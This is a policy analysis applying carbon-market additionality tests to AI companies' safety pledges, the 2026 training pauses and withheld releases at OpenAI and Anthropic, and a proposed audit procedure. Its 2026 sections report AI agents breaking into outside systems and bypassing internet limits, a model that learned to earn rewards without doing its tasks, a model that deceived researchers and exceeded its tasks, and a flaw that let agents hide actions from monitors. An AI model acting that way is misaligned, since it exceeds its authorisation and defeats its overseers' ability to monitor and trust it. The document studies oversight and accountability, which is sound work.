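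### What the 83% score measures

OpenAI's score means that Wang and colleagues found public evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators. The score shows conduct consistent with the pledge, but it doesn't show that the pledge caused that conduct, because the study doesn't estimate what OpenAI would have done otherwise. The automated part of the search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so practices already in place before the pledge could earn points.

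Companies could earn some points without changing their behavior. All 16 earned a point for reporting their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies that make no audio or visual models automatically received points for watermarking. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and excluding those four indicators would lower its score from 80% to 77%.

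Suppose that without the pledge, OpenAI would have met 22 of the indicators instead of 25, and Adobe would have met five instead of 11. The pledge would then have changed three practices at OpenAI and six at Adobe, even though Adobe's score was less than half of OpenAI's.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the promises better. That would resemble adverse selection in carbon markets, although the White House may also have approached the most safety-conscious companies first. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did. Such reports would provide some of the evidence needed for an additionality test.

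### A comparison with 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators, relying mostly on public information and a survey of the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

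| Developer | Signed the White House commitments | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | F |
| xAI | No | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

OpenAI's C is consistent with its earlier 83%. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company had done what it promised, while the institute's reviewers judged how good its safety practices were. A company can therefore do most of what a modest pledge requires and still deserve a mediocre grade.

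The four signatories took the top four places, but the pledge may not be the reason, since they are also large American companies with more business customers to satisfy than some of the others. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), xAI and Mistral had signed the later Seoul commitments and still ranked below those four. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Mistral also objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

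The grades suggest that commercial incentives have not been enough to make careful risk assessment standard across the industry. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's lead in that category to a broader set of evaluations and its work with a variety of outside testers. If such testing were profitable for every developer, we would expect fewer failing grades.

### Profitable measures that managers had overlooked

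The investment test assumes that companies notice what is profitable, but they don't always. A factory may waste fuel for years because nobody has checked the boiler. Similarly, an AI developer may ignore a profitable safeguard until a pledge makes its managers examine it. If they then adopt the safeguard because of the pledge, it is additional even though it is profitable.

Rewards for outsiders who report flaws in AI systems are a possible example. Wang and colleagues were surprised by the low scores for this promise, because companies have natural incentives to publicise such rewards. Eight of the 16 signatories scored zero. These scores make it more plausible that companies overlook useful measures, but they also show that signing a pledge didn't solve the problem for half of the signatories. The rewards may also be less profitable than they appear, since someone has to check the reports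 and fix the flaws.

Any developer could claim to have overlooked a profitable measure, so the claim needs evidence. Internal plans from before the pledge might show that managers had never considered the measure, or had rejected it because of a mistaken cost estimate. As with the Seoul frameworks, the pledge should get credit only for how much sooner it led the developer to adopt the measure.

### Practices that earlier pledges made common

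The common-practice test has the opposite weakness, since a measure may be widespread only because earlier pledges spread it. The CDM deals with this by leaving credited plants out of the count. Doing the same in the study by Wang and colleagues would remove all 16 companies, because all had signed, and leave none for comparison.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published safety frameworks following the Seoul summit. Three of the twelve had in fact published theirs before it. Frameworks would qualify as common practice if counted in 2026, which could hide whatever effect the Seoul pledge had.

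Each pledge needs its own baseline. For the Seoul pledge, an assessor should count the frameworks from before May 2024. For the White House accord of September 2026, the baseline should also include any frameworks that the Seoul pledge may have produced, since companies already had them when they signed the accord. Those frameworks can therefore be additional for the Seoul pledge but not for the accord.

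That reasoning fails if companies would have abandoned the practice without a new pledge. Axios reported in July 2026 that AI companies were retreating from safety pledges. According to NDTV, the institute's report also found that several companies that once banned military use of their technology had "gradually reversed course". A ban that turns away paying customers is hard to explain commercially, so these bans may well have been restraint while they lasted. A promise to restore them would go beyond the companies' current practice, even though the bans are not new.

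## Pauses and withheld AI releases in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work in 2026, mostly after AI agents they were training or testing got into outside systems without permission. Few of these pauses fulfilled a specific pledge. The additionality test here is whether the company gave something up, so "planned practice" means whatever it would have done after the same events to protect its own business.

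A factory that shuts down a production line after a fire loses output, but it isn't showing restraint, because it has to repair the line anyway. A developer whose agents have broken into another company's systems also has to find the fault. It may face lawsuits, and customers may not want a model that behaves this way. A pause is stronger evidence of restraint if the developer also stops work that the fault did not affect, or keeps work stopped after finishing the repair, because self-interest explains such a pause less well.

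### Leakage and permanence

Two ideas from carbon markets help to measure what a pause achieved. One is leakage, which for a pause means that the risky work moves elsewhere. The other is permanence, which means that the benefit lasts. A protected forest, for example, can burn down ten years later.

Suppose a developer planned to use 1,000 units of computing on a risky kind of training in August. It pauses this training for half the month, which cuts 500 units. It then moves 200 of those units to smaller runs of the same kind, and in September it uses 250 more units than planned to catch up. The lasting reduction is 500 − 200 − 250, or 50 units. If a rival trains more because of the pause, the reduction is even smaller.

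The comparison with carbon is imperfect because better safeguards make a training run less dangerous, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same harm wherever a factory emits it. If the developer spends the two weeks installing monitoring, the pause reduces the danger even if the developer later makes up all 500 units. Permanence therefore matters more for the safeguards than for the pause.

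### OpenAI's August slowdown

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The announcement gave no dates for the pause, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the start in July. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

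OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stresses in its newsletter *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research or training. Some of the stopped work could therefore have moved into smaller runs. OpenAI says it used those runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards, but it gave no figures for the computing they used.

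The need to fix security problems is enough to explain OpenAI's two-week pause. OpenAI used the time to tighten security in its research environments and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Any company that had just discovered such a gap would have wanted to close it. The pause also covered some training of Astra, which had no part in the July breach, but the fault plausibly affected that work too, because OpenAI was also removing vulnerable services that its research systems shared.

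Nobody outside the company knows what the pause cost. Experts told Fortune that investigating the breach had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, but this estimate excludes the lost training time. Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology news site tbreak. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed it but said that the details and follow-through mattered.

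The hold on the largest run is harder to explain as repair, because OpenAI said it wanted more than a fixed network before going ahead. It wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

But the length of the hold depends on a date that OpenAI has not published. The company called the run "planned" in August and said in September that it had "restarted" it, so it isn't clear whether the run had begun before the hold. The hold delayed the run by four weeks if the run was due to start on 1 August, or by three days if it was due to start on 25 August. OpenAI was also preparing to launch Astra, so the run may have had to wait for staff or computing anyway.

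### The delay to Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It slowed work on the model and told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI still intended to release Astra.

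OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI had not published a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how many days the delay lasted.

OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, both during development and before release. Some delay was therefore already planned, unless the company would otherwise have broken its own rules. The framework itself may still deserve credit for that delay, just as the Seoul pledge, unlike the White House accord, may deserve credit for safety frameworks.

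The limits on Astra's use have lasted longer than the delay. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and warned other customers that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI loses some business for as long as these limits remain. But the framework also required safeguards against misuse, so the limits too were largely planned.

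### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic announced its first halt on 30 July. It stopped cyber evaluations that could reach the internet while it reviewed its testing systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A month later, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), saying it had paused all outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Reuters reported on 31 August that the outside tests had resumed after several weeks.

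These tests are themselves a safety measure, so stopping them was not obviously restraint. A company that stops them without also delaying its releases will know less about the dangers of the models it sells. Anthropic seems to have paused the outside tests to fix how they were run, since it restarted them once it had security practices for its testers to follow, such as checking before each test that the model cannot reach the internet.

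Anthropic also paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitoring program. The July incidents had happened in an outside evaluator's systems, so Anthropic did more than address the immediate fault when it paused its own training.

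However, Anthropic was already repairing these environments before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding that the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, and reinstated those only after fixing them. A model that learns to cheat is also a worse product, so Anthropic had a commercial reason for this work. The August pause may have been the next stage of the same overhaul, although the April freeze stopped only changes to the environments, not training.

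In April Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. The move came before the July incidents, so it was not a response to them. But Anthropic says its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and a company that fears theft has its own reasons to protect itself.

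Around the same time, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that the company had given more than 150 organisations access by June. The model was evidently in demand, so withholding it from everyone else probably cost Anthropic sales. But a shortage of computing power could have led to the same decision, and outsiders cannot see how many customers the company had the capacity to serve.

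### The commitment Anthropic dropped

Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It did so when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. Its stated reasons included what could happen if one developer paused alone to put safety measures in place.

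This argument about leakage has some force, but leakage would have to be very large to make a pause worthless. If a pause prevents 100 units of risky training and rivals respond with 30 extra units, the net reduction is 70 units. For the pause to do harm overall, rivals would have to add more training than the pause removed, or do the extra training much more carelessly. A rival already training as fast as its chips allow can't easily add more when a competitor stops.

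Anthropic later responded to the problem of leakage by calling, in August, for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. A pause that covered every major developer would leave few places for the work to move, much as a national cap on logging prevents loggers from moving to the next forest.

The withdrawn commitment also lacked permanence, because Anthropic could cancel it before having to stop anything. It may still have had an effect, since a developer that expects to have to stop may invest in safeguards earlier. Showing that Anthropic did so would require internal records. The commitment cannot explain the August pauses, because Anthropic had dropped it six months earlier.

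### OpenAI's wider pause in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

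OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The 11 days in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. The company announced the wider pause on 25 September, so the other work may have stopped for as little as six days.

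OpenAI stopped the affected run in line with an August instruction to its teams to pause any activity that set off a serious alert they could not quickly dismiss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the company suspended internal access to a model after it misbehaved. OpenAI went further this time by also stopping its other runs, which it could have left going while it blocked the one faulty network route.

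The wider pause turned out to be useful. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own systems, and the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI did not know about these flaws when it stopped the work, so the need to fix them does not explain its decision.

Political pressure is a stronger rival explanation. Condon reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down at the time. If pressure caused the pause, the lawmakers deserve much of the credit for stopping the work.

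The pause's lasting effect depends on the repairs. OpenAI resumed training with its models cut off from the internet, and reconnecting them would undo part of what the pause achieved. In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified this by late October.

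### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had expected to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch in late September because the model had not met its safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

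Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the scrapped model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. These shortcomings are also product defects, because a business that hands a long project to an AI agent wants it to do both.

OpenAI had sold an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had similar defects. It later found that, with safeguards off, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of one set of simulated tests. This suggests OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra to a higher standard. But the company had already said in August that it would demand stronger evidence of good behaviour, so the higher standard may have been planned practice by the time it tested Astra.

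OpenAI also had a substitute to sell. It had released GPT-6 Sol the week before the cancellation and soon upgraded it to GPT-6.1, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. In the next generation, Sol came within half a point of Astra on a demanding coding test at about a fifth of the cost. If the gap between the 6.1 models was similar, OpenAI could have served many of the same customers without GPT-6.1 Astra. But Sol is less suited to the hardest projects, which were supposed to be GPT-6.1 Astra's strength.

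GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. The cancelled model stayed unreleased, but the restraint lasted only if its replacement behaves better. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2. Investors would have given it reasons both to avoid another embarrassing failure and not to fall behind Anthropic.

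### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. If Altman made his pledge only because of Anthropic's promise, the promise had the opposite effect to leakage, because it made a rival more careful.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, as of mid-October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

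Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Daily access and the right to publish without approval were probably new. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, which suggests that Anthropic gave up some control it would have preferred to keep.

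Anthropic's other two arrangements add less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, but it had already reviewed the previous report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work, which gives Accenture the same conflict of interest as the carbon certifier.

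OpenAI moved later and offered less, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

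OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. If the accord alone explains the agreements, the pledge has so far added nothing. There are also doubts about how freely staff can talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

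Both companies may also see evaluators as a cheaper alternative to slowing down. Hosting six visiting evaluators costs far less than losing a week of training, and their presence could help persuade lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary. If so, METR's access would still be new, but the companies would be sacrificing less by granting it.

The verdicts below are inferences from company statements and news reports. Each could change if the company published the document in the last column.

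| Case | Beyond planned practice? | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Likely not | The repair plan, showing which runs had to stop |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Undecidable | The training schedule from before the July breach |
| Delay to GPT-6 Astra | Likely not | The release schedule from before 7 August |
| Anthropic's halt of cyber evaluations | Likely not | Release plans, showing whether any model waited for the tests |
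| Anthropic's pause of risky training environments | Undecidable | The list of environments already due for repair before July |
| Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos publicly | Undecidable | Forecasts of sales and computing capacity from April |
| Anthropic's former commitment to pause | Undecidable | A record of any decision that it changed |
| OpenAI's wider September pause | Likely, for 11 days at most | The internal record of why OpenAI extended the pause to other work |
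| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Undecidable | Release criteria written before the tests, with the model's results |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Likely | Draft agreements from before 12 September |
| OpenAI's agreements with evaluators | Undecidable | Draft agreements from before 12 September and from before the accord |

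## An additionality procedure for AI pledges and its limits

In most of the 2026 cases, only an internal company document could have shown whether a pause or delay went beyond what the company already planned to do. An auditor who asks for that document afterwards must trust its date and hope that someone kept it. A better procedure would start before the company makes a pledge. The procedure proposed below combines the carbon tests with existing ideas for AI audits, and nobody seems to have tried it. It is illustrated throughout with an invented developer that pledges six weeks of outside testing before each major release.

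### Depositing plans before the pledge

The developer would deposit its safety plans with a trusted body, such as a government AI institute, every three months. The schedule has to be regular because a developer that files a plan only when it is negotiating a pledge can write the plan to make the pledge look additional.

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what developers could disclose before they train a model, including the dates, computing power and capabilities they expect, which evaluators will test the model, and for how many weeks. Belfield wants to give governments warning and let them check later whether the company followed through, but the same record could also serve as a baseline. The invented developer's latest plan gives outside testers two weeks.

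Developers already have this information, so filing it would take little work. They may worry that rivals will learn their release dates and rush to release first, which is a good reason to keep the deposit confidential. A developer that distrusts even the government could deposit a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The developer could still cheat by depositing fingerprints of several plans and later producing the most convenient one, so the trusted body should accept only one fingerprint from each developer per quarter.

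A plan with a reliable date can still be false, so the auditor should compare it with budgets, contracts with testers and what the company told its investors, much as the Article 6.4 rules require for carbon projects. Belfield adds that the training time, computing power, data and expected capabilities should be consistent with one another. That check could expose a false training schedule, but it would reveal little about how much safety testing the managers intended.

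### Defining the measure

The auditor then turns the pledge into something countable, before seeing any results. The text of the pledge is usually public, but it may be too vague to use. Under the White House commitment to protect children, Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Nobody could say how far this work went beyond what Meta already planned. A pledge of six weeks of testing by an outside team would be much easier to count.

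A developer could keep even a precise pledge by testing its best-known model and neglecting the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this mistake "portfolio blindness" when an auditor makes it. Testing can also start too late. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do more embedded evaluation, but the example supports it. The definition should therefore state when testing must begin and which models the pledge covers, including those used only inside the company.

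### Running the four tests

| Test | Who holds the evidence | How a developer could fake it | Finding in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The trusted body | Planning less testing on paper than it intends | The plan allowed two weeks |
| Law | Anyone, since laws are public | Interpreting a legal duty too narrowly | A new law requires three weeks |
| Commercial | The developer and its customers | Leaving out customers who demand testing | A bank's contract requires four weeks |
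| Common practice | Rival developers and the trusted body | Choosing a convenient comparison group | Three of nine developers test for six weeks without a pledge |

The baseline is the highest of the first three figures, so the pledge adds two weeks, not the four it would add if the plan alone set the baseline. If the bank signed its contract before the developer filed its plan, the auditor should also ask why the plan allowed only two weeks.

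Under the CDM's thresholds, six weeks of testing is not yet common practice in this example. Three of the nine developers test for that long, which exceeds the one-fifth threshold, but the rule also requires at least four. With so few developers, one more company doing the same would reverse the result.

### Comparing early and late adopters

Suppose developers who signed the pledge early increased their outside testing from two weeks to six over a year, while those who had not yet signed went from one week to three. The early signers added four weeks and the others added two, so the pledge might account for the two-week difference.

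Adverse selection probably makes those two weeks an overestimate. A developer could even time its signature to come just before an increase it had already planned. The auditor also needs plans from companies that have made no pledge, and those companies have little reason to provide them.

### Checking for reversal

The auditor should return at fixed intervals and after major events, such as a new model or a serious incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that they lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their commitments after six months.

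Release records and testers' invoices would show whether testing still lasted six weeks. The developer holds most of these records, and it could keep to six weeks while giving testers less access, so the auditor should interview the testers too. If testing falls back to two weeks after a year, the pledge deserves credit only for the releases in that year.

### Publishing a graded finding

The published finding should show how likely the measure is to exceed planned practice, by how much, and how far readers can trust that conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, with very rough cost estimates.

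| Assurance | Length | Cost | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
| Moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Long-running concealment |
| High | Several years | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception |
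| Very high | Continuous | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques nobody has foreseen |

Limited assurance is too weak for this purpose because it relies heavily on what the company says. At the moderate level, auditors see records of decisions and interview staff from several departments, which should be enough for most pledges. But they could still miss a developer that had filed false plans for two years. The higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

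*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds documents without a good reason. In an additionality test, that would mean treating the pledged measure as already planned. But some refusals are legitimate. Anthropic withholds legally privileged material even from METR, and lawyers may well have advised on the wording of a pledge.

The auditor must also be free to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. A company with that power could suppress a finding that its pledge was empty. OpenAI's terms for Apollo restrict publication of what staff say, which could keep an employee's account of the original plans out of the report. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and be open about redactions and limits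 on access.

The external auditors that companies promised in the White House accord could do this work. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But they have little reason to volunteer for an additionality test that could embarrass them. A government offering something in return for a pledge is better placed to require the test.

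### Adding up uncertain measures

A developer will often pledge several measures at once. Suppose an auditor judges that four of them are 90%, 50%, 20% and 5% likely to exceed planned practice. Discounting each by its probability gives:

0.90 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 1.65

The developer should therefore get credit for 1.65 measures instead of four. This is the number that would be additional on average if the auditor's probabilities were right. It does not mean that any single measure is partly additional.

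The total counts unlike measures equally, which can matter more than the discount. Suppose someone values a public report at 1 point, a reward for finding flaws at 2, an outside audit at 5 and a pause in dangerous training at 20. The table shows the same four probabilities assigned to these measures in opposite orders.

| Measure | Value | Probability, first case | Discounted value | Probability, reverse case | Discounted value |
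|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public report | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reward for finding flaws | 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Outside audit | 5 | 20% | 1.0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Pause in training | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 90% | 18.0 |
| Total | 28 | – | 3.9 | – | 20.95 |

The simple count is 1.65 out of four, or 41%, in both cases. Weighted by value, the developer deserves 14% of the possible credit in the first case and 75% in the reverse case. Carbon markets avoid much of this problem by counting in tonnes. AI safety has no common unit, and the values in the table are arbitrary.

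The probabilities are judgments too. A regulator discounting carbon credits can consult evaluations of similar projects, even if those evaluations disagree. No comparable record exists for AI pledges, so nobody can check whether measures that auditors give a 20% chance of being additional turn out to be additional a fifth of the time.

Developers could also inflate the total with trivial promises. Ten measures, each with a 5% chance of being additional, would add as much as one with a 50% chance. An auditor should therefore publish the probability for each measure and use the total, at most, as a reason not to count all four in full.

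### Too few developers, and rivals that react

Comparison groups work best when there are many similar cases that don't affect one another. Neither condition holds for leading AI developers.

Suppose one of nine developers makes a pledge and then improves its safety practices more than the other eight. Even if the pledge had no effect, there was a one in nine (11%) chance that this developer would improve most. Researchers often look for a probability of 5% or less, which would take at least 20 developers.

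Rivals also react to each other. Suppose all 30 units of leakage in the earlier example came from one rival. An auditor who used that rival as the comparison group would add its 30 extra units to the 100 that the pause removed and credit the pause with 130, nearly twice its real effect of 70.

Imitation causes the opposite error. If OpenAI had fully matched Anthropic's access for evaluators, as Altman promised, comparing the two companies would have shown no effect, even if Anthropic's promise had influenced both. Auditors should therefore report changes across the industry alongside any comparison between companies, though they often won't be able to tell what caused those changes.

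### Plans that change or were never serious

A carbon project's baseline may last for years, but an AI developer's plans can be out of date within months. OpenAI, for example, replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in less than two months. When a company departs from an old plan, the reason may be a test result or a rival's launch rather than its pledge.

Plans written as rules should last longer than schedules. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes "if-then commitments", which require a developer to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a given level of capability. For example, a developer could commit not to release to the public any model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction until the model has reliable safeguards. If the developer deposited such a rule before making a pledge, the auditor could apply it to whatever model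 the developer built. The developer could still change the rule, but the trusted body would have a record of the change.

A developer could also invent a reckless plan to win praise for dropping it, much as some factories made extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it. For example, it might deposit a plan for no outside testing and then "concede" six weeks of it. To prevent this, the auditor could assume that the developer would have tested at least as much as it did for its last release, unless budgets or cancelled contracts show that it had already begun to cut back. Depositing a reckless plan with a government body might also provoke the regulation that the developer hoped to avoid.

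Early adopters have the opposite problem. In carbon markets, a country that subsidises wind power early can lower its own baseline. Similarly, an AI developer that already does six weeks of testing gets no credit for pledging six, while one that goes from none to three gets credit for all three. A company that expects this may postpone improvements until it can include them in a pledge.

Counting every improvement since a fixed date would protect early adopters, but it would also reward changes that companies would have made anyway, which was the weakness of the CDM's rule on wind subsidies. A better remedy is to publish each developer's level of testing next to its change, so readers can see that the developer that earned no credit still does twice as much testing as the one that improved.

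### What a pledge can do without changing conduct

An additionality test probably undervalues pledges that only record existing practice. A developer that tests for six weeks but has never promised to do so can cut testing to two weeks, and outsiders may not notice. Once it has made the promise, journalists have a commitment to check, and employees can cite it when a manager wants to launch early. Under California's law, a practice that a large developer writes into its safety framework can also become a legal duty, at least until the company revises the framework.

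Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page is useful even if Anthropic had already planned everything on it, but outsiders still need to check what a company reports about itself. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for reporting software flaws as evidence that it had kept its White House commitment, but did not say whether the rewards covered its AI systems.

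The Carnegie Endowment primer argues that voluntary if-then commitments also let companies try out rules that governments might later adopt, and help them plan safeguards. It quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams "have had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for the next level of its safety framework. This suggests that a commitment can change a company's behavior long before a model triggers it. But the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which was growing quickly anyway and later dropped its commitment to pause.

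An auditor should credit these benefits but ask separately whether the pledge changed the developer's conduct, whether it keeps the conduct from lapsing, and whether the conduct is adequate. The table gives answers for three invented developers, assuming that eight weeks of outside testing is adequate.

| Developer | Testing before the pledge | Just after | Two years later | Did the pledge change conduct? | Did it hold conduct in place? | Is the conduct adequate? |
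|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks, while similar developers without a pledge fell to 3 | No | Probably | No |
| B | None | 4 weeks | 1 week | Probably | Mostly not | No |
| C | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks, which a law now requires | No | No, the law is enough | Yes |

Preventing backsliding is a kind of additionality, with a baseline that falls over time. Developer A's pledge added nothing on the day it signed but may have preserved three weeks of testing two years later. Evidence of this benefit appears only when a developer has a reason to retreat, such as a rival's upcoming launch, so claiming it for a new pledge is a forecast.

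Adequacy is harder to judge because it depends on the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying "pacing commitments", or promises to slow down, is premature. Companies don't make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Without such a measure, an auditor can still count weeks of testing and compare them with a dated plan, but the pledge could pass the additionality test even if the extra weeks reveal nothing useful.

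The most important question depends on the decision. A legislature that drops a testing bill in return for developer A's pledge gets no extra testing now, so it should ask whether the pledge would prevent cuts to testing as reliably as a law. A hospital choosing an AI model needs adequate testing, whatever the cause, so it should prefer developer C even though C's pledge changed nothing.
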